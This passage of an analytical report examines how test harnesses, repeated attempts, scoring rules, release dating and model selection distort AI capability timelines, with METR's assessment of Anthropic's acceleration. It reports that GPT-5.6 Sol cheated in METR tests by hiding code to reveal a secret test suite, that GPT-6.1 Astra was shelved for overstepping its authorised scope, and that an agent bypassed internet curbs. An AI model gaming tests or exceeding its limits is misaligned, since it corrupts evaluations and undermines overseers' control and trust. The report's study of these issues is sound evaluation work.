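ARC Prize normally tests models without tools or the ability to run code. It made an exception for Astra in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs in an isolated environment. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added one program for combat and another for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

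NVIDIA ran Claude Opus 5 in AVO, an agent system originally built for software engineering. AVO can edit code, run commands and keep memory across conversations, and it includes a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. Opus 5 scored 100 on the public games, compared with the official score of 30% on the semi-private ones. NVIDIA warns against reading the gap as a measurement of what AVO contributes. The games, reasoning effort, memory and tools all differed, so the gap can't show how much the tools contributed either.

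The effect of repeated attempts is easier to isolate. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra's lead is 32 points with one attempt each and 31 points with four, so the number of attempts barely affects the lead as long as both models get the same number. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would raise the lead to 43 points, and comparing Astra's single-attempt score with Sol's four-attempt score would lower it to 19.

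Sol solved 68.7% of tasks when given four attempts, compared with 55.9% when given one. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved 96% of them (1 − 0.441⁴). The difference means that Sol's failures were concentrated on tasks it failed repeatedly. The benefit of extra attempts therefore depends on the mix of tasks and has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

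The benefit of extra attempts can also be mistaken for an improvement in the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which an AI agent repeatedly runs a benchmark, studies the failures and rewrites its own harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave these methods and some simpler ones the same budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table below shows each method's average across three models, with and without access to the benchmark's own tests.

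| Method | Average score without tests | Average score with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, best one chosen | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Harness rewritten over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Choosing the best of five attempts worked better than rewriting the harness. Rewriting it without the tests lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, so a newer harness isn't always a better one. Using the tests to pick the best of five attempts raised the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's score from 56.9% to 74.1%, close to the full GPT-5.4's 75.9% on a single attempt. A chart that mixed single-attempt and best-of-five scores would make a small, cheap model look almost as good as a much stronger one.

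The first row also gives an idea of the noise in the scores. The researchers measured the same single-attempt set-up twice, averaging two runs each time, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one measurement and 56.9% in the other, so differences of two or three points between configurations are not worth interpreting.

### The scoring rule

The largest effect in these paired comparisons comes from METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where three scoring rules gave very different time horizons for the same runs.

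Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
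|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The 270-hour figure is 24 times the 11.3-hour figure, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of rule changes the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. METR (2026) does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

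Counting a cheating run as a failure is too harsh if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it avoided. Excluding cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR's standard rule seems the most sensible for a timeline because it credits only legitimate solutions. METR also judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

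The rule has little effect on a model that rarely cheats. If newer models cheat more, it mainly shifts the recent points on the curve. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change in the harness could also shift the result.

Partial credit raises a similar question. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI's launch table gives partial scores, which reward a model for completing part of a task: 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All-or-nothing scoring would count only the tasks that a model finished completely. Suppose a model finishes a share f of the tasks and earns an average credit of p on the rest. Its partial score s is then f + (1 − f)p, which gives

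f = (s − p) / (1 − p).

If both OpenAI models earned an average credit of 0.5 on unfinished tasks, Astra would have finished 45% of the tasks and Sol 31%. Astra's lead would then be 14 points under all-or-nothing scoring, compared with 7 points under partial scoring. The 0.5 is an assumption, but for any average credit p that two models share on unfinished tasks, the all-or-nothing gap is 1/(1 − p) times the partial-scoring gap.

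Both rules are valid. Partial completion may matter to someone who will check and finish the work, but someone who wants to hand over the whole job needs the all-or-nothing figure. A timeline has to use the same rule throughout.

### How unequal settings bend a timeline

Let each model's observed score be the sum of two parts: m, what it would score under some fixed reference settings, and s, the bonus from the settings it actually had. A least-squares slope is additive, so

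observed slope = slope of m + slope of s.

If the test settings add the same amount to every model's score, the slope of the trend line doesn't change, but if they add more to the scores of newer models, the line overstates how fast the models themselves improved.

If four models are released at four-month intervals and each scores 5 points higher than the last under the reference settings, the true slope is 15 points a year. If the settings actually used add 0, 2, 4 and 6 points to their scores, in order of release, the observed slope is 21 points a year. If only the newest model gets the extra 6 points, the observed slope is about 20 points a year, but the last step is 11 points after two steps of 5, so progress would appear to have just doubled in speed.

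A chart that keeps old scores as first recorded can easily make the effect of a new harness look like an improvement in the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives first recorded scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those runs predate the Provider Adapter, so joining them to Astra's 99.9% would attribute the effect of the new harness to the new model.

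OpenAI's launch table put scores from different harnesses on a single row, with Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI noted in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's harness. The comparison spread without the footnote, and The Next Web later acknowledged repeating it in its launch coverage. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in the table and by 55 when both use the Standard harness, so the other 37 points come from the change of harness.

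Astra was far better than Sol in either harness, but the 92-point gain comes from comparing them in different ones. That figure overstates the improvement by 37 points if both models should be compared in the Standard harness. The overstatement is smaller if both should be compared with OpenAI's settings, which also raise Sol's score, to 38.3% on the public games. Astra's gain is then about 62 points, slightly more than with the Standard harness. It would probably be larger still on the semi-private games, where Sol has done worse.

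Unequal settings can also make a slope too shallow. OpenAI trains its recent models to keep their reasoning during a long task, so a harness that discards the reasoning may hold back newer models more than older ones that never relied on it. Similarly, when METR moved to new evaluation software, o3 had a shorter time horizon in the new software than in the old. Testing only new models in the new software would have put them at a slight disadvantage to the older points on the chart.

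### Retesting older models

Running older models in newer harnesses is the direct way to find out how much of a trend comes from better harnesses. Researchers have begun to do this on ARC-AGI-3's public games, which anyone can download.

| Model | Configuration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning retained, compaction on | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | VISTA harness | 99.0% |
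| Claude Opus 4.8 | Official harness | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well-engineered harness, repeated attempts | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harness rewritten for each game | 77.5% |

*VISTA* (2026) presents a harness that lets a model play the games directly through images of the screen. With it, Sol completed every public game and lost its last point only because it used more actions than people did. Claude Opus 5 scored 100. The Opus 4.8 results outside the official harness come from Wang and colleagues, who gave the last two configurations equal budgets. Rewriting the harness had helped little on Terminal-Bench, but it raised the score on these games by about 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit the method because they are long and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback along the way.

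These figures suggest that, with the right software, models from before Astra could already achieve much of the apparent jump in scores in the summer of 2026. The official scores for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Astra are about 1.5%, 30% and 63%. With the most elaborate harnesses, the same models score 77.5%, 100% and 99.9%, although Astra's result is for different games. We can't calculate a rate of progress from the second series either, because two of its three scores are at or near the maximum.

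The retests call for caution because a person who builds a harness for published games can put some of their own understanding of them into it. The Decoder reported that in an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on an environment the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues rewrote the harness for each game, which gives the builder even more opportunity to add such knowledge.

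NVIDIA's result is less open to this objection, because AVO's core design came from work on speeding up programs for graphics chips. But its game interface borrowed ideas from VISTA, and NVIDIA tested AVO only on the public set. Running VISTA and AVO with older models on the semi-private games would give much better evidence of how much a modern harness helps a model with games nobody has prepared for.

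Retesting is also limited to models that are still available, which is why METR could re-estimate fewer than half of its earlier models. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running each new harness on older models before developers retire them. Even two or three models tested in both harnesses would show roughly how much scores change, though the results for Sol and Astra suggest that the change will differ between models.

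### Identical settings, best settings or equal cost

Evaluators have three main ways to make a comparison fair. The first is to give every model identical settings, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. This measures how well different models perform with the same interface and help. It is the best way to measure the models alone, and it keeps old and new results comparable as long as the harness stays the same. WeirdML V2 also uses this method, with fixed limits, and its results show no acceleration. The drawbacks are that one interface may suit some models better than others, and that people rarely use commercial models in such a bare form.

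The second is to give each model its best settings. This measures what a capable user could get from each model at the time, which is usually what matters for judging a risk or a product. The Provider Adapter is an attempt at this, and the ECI does something similar by taking each model's best result. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results for Sol by calling general-purpose settings fair if the developer did not create them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered it tolerable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

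Nobody knows whether the search for a model's best settings has finished. Sol's best public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and then to 99.0%, with no change to the model. People also put more of this effort into newer models, so a timeline of best results stays biased upward unless somebody keeps looking for better settings for the older ones.

The third is to hold cost equal, which shows how much performance a given sum buys. This can reverse a ranking. Astra's list price is two and a half times Sol's, and Artificial Analysis found it 75% more expensive per task at maximum effort. Both models scored 61 on the version of its index in use at launch, so by that measure Sol offered the same performance for much less. On ARC-AGI-3, accounting for cost strengthens the case for the Provider Adapter harness, since Astra's runs with it were cheaper than its Standard runs at every effort level and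 also scored higher.

Comparing models at equal cost requires a definition of cost, because a dollar buys more computation every year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the fall in hardware costs, it attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms. A timeline with a constant dollar budget therefore reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins as well as better models. Holding the number of tokens constant removes the effect of prices, but it treats a token from a small model as equal to one from a model that needs many times the computation.

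An equal-cost timeline can also miss when a new ability first appears, because the first model to have it may need a budget far above the limit. If ARC Prize had enforced its own $10,000 ceiling in September, it could not have completed any of Astra's twelve runs.

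## Which models are plotted, and on what date

Even after testing every model under the same settings, researchers must choose which models to plot and what date to give each one. Both choices became harder in 2026, when companies kept some of their strongest models to themselves. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is based partly on models the public cannot use.

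### Models that never reach the chart

A release history omits models that their developers withhold, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release it to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On a chart of releases, OpenAI's line runs from GPT-6 Astra, in September, to whatever the company releases next. If that model builds on GPT-6.1's improvements, the chart will show the gains from both models as a single step.

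The effect of leaving out a model depends on why its developer held it back. A disappointing model would not have set a record, so omitting it does not change a chart of record-setters. A model that its developer considers too dangerous is probably one of the strongest, so omitting it makes the frontier look lower than it is. GPT-6.1 Astra does not clearly fit either case, since a model can overstep its instructions whether or not it is more capable than its predecessor.

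Withheld models change the slope of the public trend line only if the delay between internal and public models changes. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 15 points a year. If its best public model always trails its best internal one by three months, the public line has the same slope but is shifted three months later. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public line shows only nine months of progress that year, a rise of about 11 points.

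The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the internal models Anthropic had in the autumn of 2026, under the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also identified a much older one, called Unreleased 2022.

Other models reach the public, but their developers withdraw them before a particular evaluator can test them. Withdrawals mostly remove old models, so they leave less data for the early part of a trend. Anyone claiming that progress has sped up needs that data for comparison.

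Evaluators also skip models. Because evaluations are slow, it makes sense to start with the models most likely to set a record. A timeline of record-setters loses nothing if the evaluator guesses correctly, but after a wrong guess it dates an advance too late or misses it altogether. Evaluators usually have to base the guess on other benchmark results, often the developer's own, so launch scores can influence which models get into even an independent survey. A survey that leaves out the models not expected to set records also can't show whether a developer behind the leader was speeding up in the months before it set one.

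### Three dates for one model

A model has at least three dates: when its developer finished training it, when an evaluator tested it, and when customers could first use it. The release date is easy to verify and suits questions about what the public could do with AI at a given time. The end of training suits questions about the pace of research, but companies often keep it secret. The test date partly reflects how busy the evaluator was, and retesting a model should not change where it appears on the chart. GPT-2, for example, should stay in 2019 even if METR tests it again.

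Training also has no sharp end, because developers can keep improving a model after the main run. METR's chart of Anthropic's models includes both Model 3 and an earlier version, Model 3 Early. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates as public models, and inferred that each is a different checkpoint, or saved version, of the same underlying model as its public counterpart.

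If the time between training and release never changed, the choice between those two dates would shift the whole line sideways without changing its slope. In the invented example below, a developer finishes a model every four months, and each scores 5 points higher than the last. The developer usually releases a model three months after finishing it, but waits five months to release the third.

| Model | Score | Training ends | Release | Apparent rate since the previous release |
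|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | month 0 | month 3 | |
| Second | 135 | month 4 | month 7 | 15 points a year |
| Third | 140 | month 8 | month 13 | 10 points a year |
| Fourth | 145 | month 12 | month 15 | 30 points a year |

When models are plotted by release date, progress slows down and then triples in speed, but when they are plotted by the date training ended, it is a steady 15 points a year. The rate from the first release to the last is also 15 points a year, so the delay between the end of training and release distorts comparisons between short periods the most.

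The pauses of 2026 moved dates in several ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

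Delaying a release moves only the release date, so an analyst can remove the delay by plotting the date training ended instead. Pausing training moves that date too, and pausing evaluation can postpone the test. None of these delays means that researchers have become worse at improving models. If scores rise 15 points a year, a two-week pause lowers the score expected on a given date by about 0.6 points, too little to notice on most charts. Shelving a model indefinitely can have a much larger effect.

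Mixing release dates with end-of-training dates creates a larger error. Suppose a chart dates public models by release, three months after training, and then adds a new internal model dated by the end of its training. If that model finished training 12 months after the first public model, the chart shows them only nine months apart, and a true rate of 15 points a year appears as 20. Adding internal models only at the recent end of a timeline can therefore make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. The shared dates that dprkay noticed suggest that METR dated internal and public versions the same way, which would avoid this problem.

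### Plotting only the highest score

A chart of record-setting models has the same bias as a developer's best score from several private tests, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly luck. The size of this bias depends on how many models could have set the record.

In a group of equally capable models, scores vary by chance around the same true value. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score exceeds the true value by the following amounts on average.

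| Number of models | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 120 | 5.1 points |

If companies released 5 such models in one year and 20 in the next, the best score of the year would rise by 1.4 points on average, even though no model had improved. On the ECI, which rises 15 points a year, that is about five weeks of progress.

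The effect on the ECI is probably smaller than the figures in the table. The 90% interval for o3, from 145.3 to 148.5, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point, which halves every figure. Only models near the top count, because a model far behind the leader will almost never take the record by luck. The bias also grows slowly, and increasing the number of models from 20 to about 120 adds only 1.4 points to the excess. More frequent releases can make a trend slightly too steep, but they can't explain a doubling of the rate.

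METR's time horizons are noisier. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly one doubling. With errors that large, testing 20 equally capable models instead of 5 would raise the record by about two thirds of a doubling. But METR gives the models the same tasks, and an error that raises all their horizons together doesn't favor any of them.

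A lucky record can also make progress seem to stop. If a record is 3 points too high and models' true ability improves by 15 points a year, a later model with average luck needs more than two months of extra progress to beat it. The chart stays flat in the meantime, and the next record may look like the start of a recovery.

Fitting a line through all models removes the bias towards lucky scores, but it tracks the average model rather than the best ones. If companies start releasing more small, cheap models, the average falls even while the best models keep improving. Following one product line avoids both problems for a while. dprkay did this in one version of METR's chart, which included only Anthropic's Opus models. This compares similar models, but it misses advances that come from introducing a larger class of model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

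### How developers' choices affect estimates of algorithmic progress

The developer of each plotted model chose how much data and computing power to train it with, and that choice can mislead researchers estimating how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models' training resources with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from how quickly loss at a given level of compute fell over time.

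Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this method assumes all developers had equally good algorithms in any given year. If some had better ones, and chose their resources with that in mind, the estimate is biased. In a simplified version with only one resource, training data, the relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

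- L is the loss and D is the amount of training data.
- t is the time in years, and B is a constant.
- β sets how much extra data lowers the loss.
- β_year sets how much the loss falls each year if the amount of data stays the same.
- ε is how much better a developer's algorithms are than the norm for that year.

The rate of algorithmic progress is g = β_year/β. Researchers can observe L, D and t, but not ε. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, a regression attributes part of the algorithms' effect to the data. It then overestimates β and underestimates β_year, so its estimate of g is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the estimate of g is too high.

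Whitfill gives a plausible reason for each. A company with good data engineering may also be good at algorithms, which would make the correlation positive. But a company that can already beat its rivals with a modest data set has less reason to pay for a larger one, which would make it negative. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias always has the opposite sign to the correlation. The proof can be rearranged into a short formula:

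estimated rate = (g − k × r) / (1 + r)

Here k is the yearly growth of ln D, and r is the covariance between ln D and ε, divided by the variance of ln D around its own trend. If r is zero, the estimate is correct. Because k multiplies r, the bias is larger when data sets grow quickly.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation, using the real data-set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. Setting k to 0.95 and r to 0.25 or −0.25 in the formula gives almost the same results. Whitfill warns that the size of the bias depends on how much algorithms are assumed to vary between developers.

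There is some evidence that the real bias is upward. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' data. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small would make algorithmic progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

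The formula suggests that, in this simplified model, selection can't account for the whole difference in β. For selection to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, r would have to be about −0.89. With k at 0.95, Ho and colleagues' estimate of roughly 90% a year would then correspond to a true rate well below zero, but algorithms have surely not been getting worse.

Whitfill's argument affects any attempt to explain the slope of a capability timeline, but not the timeline itself, which shows how fast models improve without attributing the improvement to particular causes. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which something unrelated to the quality of the algorithms changed how much compute developers used.

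### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's internal records can fill many of the gaps in a public timeline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change came from its own use of AI. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

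They interviewed about 15 key employees and received most of the data they asked for. thezvi lists benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

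METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own index. METR estimated that progress on it since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

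The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for chance variation under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR also tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any acceleration, so the 95% interval makes the result look more secure than it is.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some staff disagreed. METR had initially expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration difficult.

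METR says its judgement could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, automation of more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It could also be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models harder to measure.

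METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it could compare the growth rates directly using Anthropic's compute records. Its estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The Indian Express writes that employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR regarded such answers as very weak evidence, since they came from informal polls and one person's gain does not necessarily speed up the whole company.

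### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. According to thezvi, METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

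The public can therefore examine the AECI result but not most of METR's reasons for thinking it is roughly right. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might reach a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show rivals how to go faster. On 5 November he promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would share its own analysis of its rate of progress.

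An earlier Anthropic report shows how much a company's omissions can matter. The public version, from August, described a large speed-up of the company's research from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

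Anthropic uses an early warning threshold to judge the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What the newest models added

Anthropic's estimates had been rising before METR published. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to the use of newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

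The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, so the two figures are consistent. On a scale where the earlier rate was 15 points a year, they correspond to about 26 and 29 points a year. The newest models strongly influence a slope fitted to so short a period because they lie at its end.

The unreleased models may also add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay found that Model 2 and Model 3 Early differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points from the public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If these two are versions of those public models, they probably have the same strengths and weaknesses, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Most of the new information would then come from the later version of Model 3 and from Model 4.

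dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. In that reading, part of the gain came from introducing a larger kind of model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested after the release of Claude Mythos Preview that its jump might be temporary if Anthropic had used more compute than usual. METR's finding about compute counts against this as an explanation for the whole year, but it does not rule out a one-off jump from a single large model.

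### Why Epoch AI's public index rose more slowly

The rate of progress on Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, changed little over the same period. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best public models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 (August 2025, ECI 150) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, ECI 167), the rate was about 16 points a year, compared with about 15 previously.

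The AECI and the ECI have different scales, so the comparison has to use ratios. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the ECI's statistical method, but because GPT-5 is fixed at 150, only an error in Astra's score could affect the calculation above. An error of 2 points would change the result by about 2 points a year, too little to explain the gap between 16 and 29.

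| Estimate | Models included | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, main estimate on the AECI | Anthropic, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other methods of analysis | varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers | whole field | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | Anthropic | about 2 (1.3–3) |
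| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | Anthropic | 1.63 |
| ECI, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | best public models | about 1.1 |

Unreleased models explain part of the gap of about 0.8 between METR's main figure and Epoch AI's index. The Haiku card reported an estimate of 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, and adding them raised it by 0.2. Peter Wildeford's argument, quoted by thezvi, that the acceleration becomes visible only when internal models are plotted therefore seems too strong. The added models mainly show that Anthropic's models kept improving quickly after Mythos.

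Different benchmarks could explain some of the rest. Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its AECI scores compared with Epoch AI's. The best check is to look at Anthropic's models on the ordinary ECI, which nostalgebraist (2024) did after METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep in late 2025 on this public index too. The data are sparse and noisy, but they suggest that Anthropic's acceleration is not only a product of its internal tests.

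The choice between plotting one developer and plotting the whole field appears to matter most. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 for Anthropic alone to 1.4 when it included all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons. METR's figures may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with the whole field misleading.

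A developer can also speed up before the field does, because a record-setting timeline doesn't show faster progress by a company that is behind until it catches up. Suppose OpenAI leads by 8 points in October 2025 and improves by 15 points a year, while Anthropic's rate rises from 15 to 29, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic catches up after about seven months. The field's record rises at the old rate until then, and by 21 points over the whole year, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. The 8-point lead is invented, but the example shows that METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 can both be right. An index that lacks Anthropic's unreleased models would show the change even later.

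nostalgebraist's breakdown by company fits this account. In 2024 the field's progress roughly doubled in speed because OpenAI's did, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's trend showed no such change. Anthropic's own increase came about a year later and allowed it to catch up. Each company therefore doubled its speed once, and the field did not double twice.

This history gives a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in its April 2026 report to reasoning models. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration should not have the same cause, if Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. METR allows that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025, but it thinks AI assistance accounts for most of the faster pace by October 2026.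 A late start with reasoning models would give Anthropic a single lasting increase in speed, whereas growing help from AI should keep its progress accelerating.

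## Which tasks are chosen to measure progress

A survey can give a misleading rate of progress if its tasks don't represent the work people care about, even if it tests every model under identical settings and dates each one correctly. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can mark, that current models fail, and that give different models different scores. These preferences are sensible, but each can change the scores on the resulting timeline or how fast they rise.

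### Tasks that a program can mark

Automatic marking makes it affordable to run hundreds of tasks on dozens of models, but it limits which kinds of task can be used. Lee points out that in real workplaces, sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes along the way, and colleagues disagree about whether the result is any good.

The restriction may also favour fields in which AI improves fastest, because developers train models on the same kinds of task. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam adds that in games, formal mathematics and parts of programming, a computer can generate unlimited training problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. A timeline built on such tasks could show faster progress than one based on work in general. Witkin shares this concern, and METR's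 newer judgement tasks partly address it.

Outside METR's task set, a job's length may not predict how hard it is for AI. METR's note on the limits of its chart mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and the METR researcher who wrote the note still doesn't know why there was no correlation. A time horizon means little for a set of jobs if the longer ones aren't reliably harder.

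### Questions that models have already failed

To make a test hard, its makers often try each candidate question on a current model and keep only the ones it gets wrong. This filtering alone can create apparent progress. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions will solve about 200 on the first run. The makers discard those, so the model's score on the remaining 800 is zero. If they run the same model again, it will solve about 160 of the 800, or 20%. A timeline that starts from the filtering run would show a 20-point gain for an unchanged model.

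Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the rebound smaller. If the model's chance of success has mean m and variance v across the candidate questions, its expected score on the rerun is

m − v / (1 − m).

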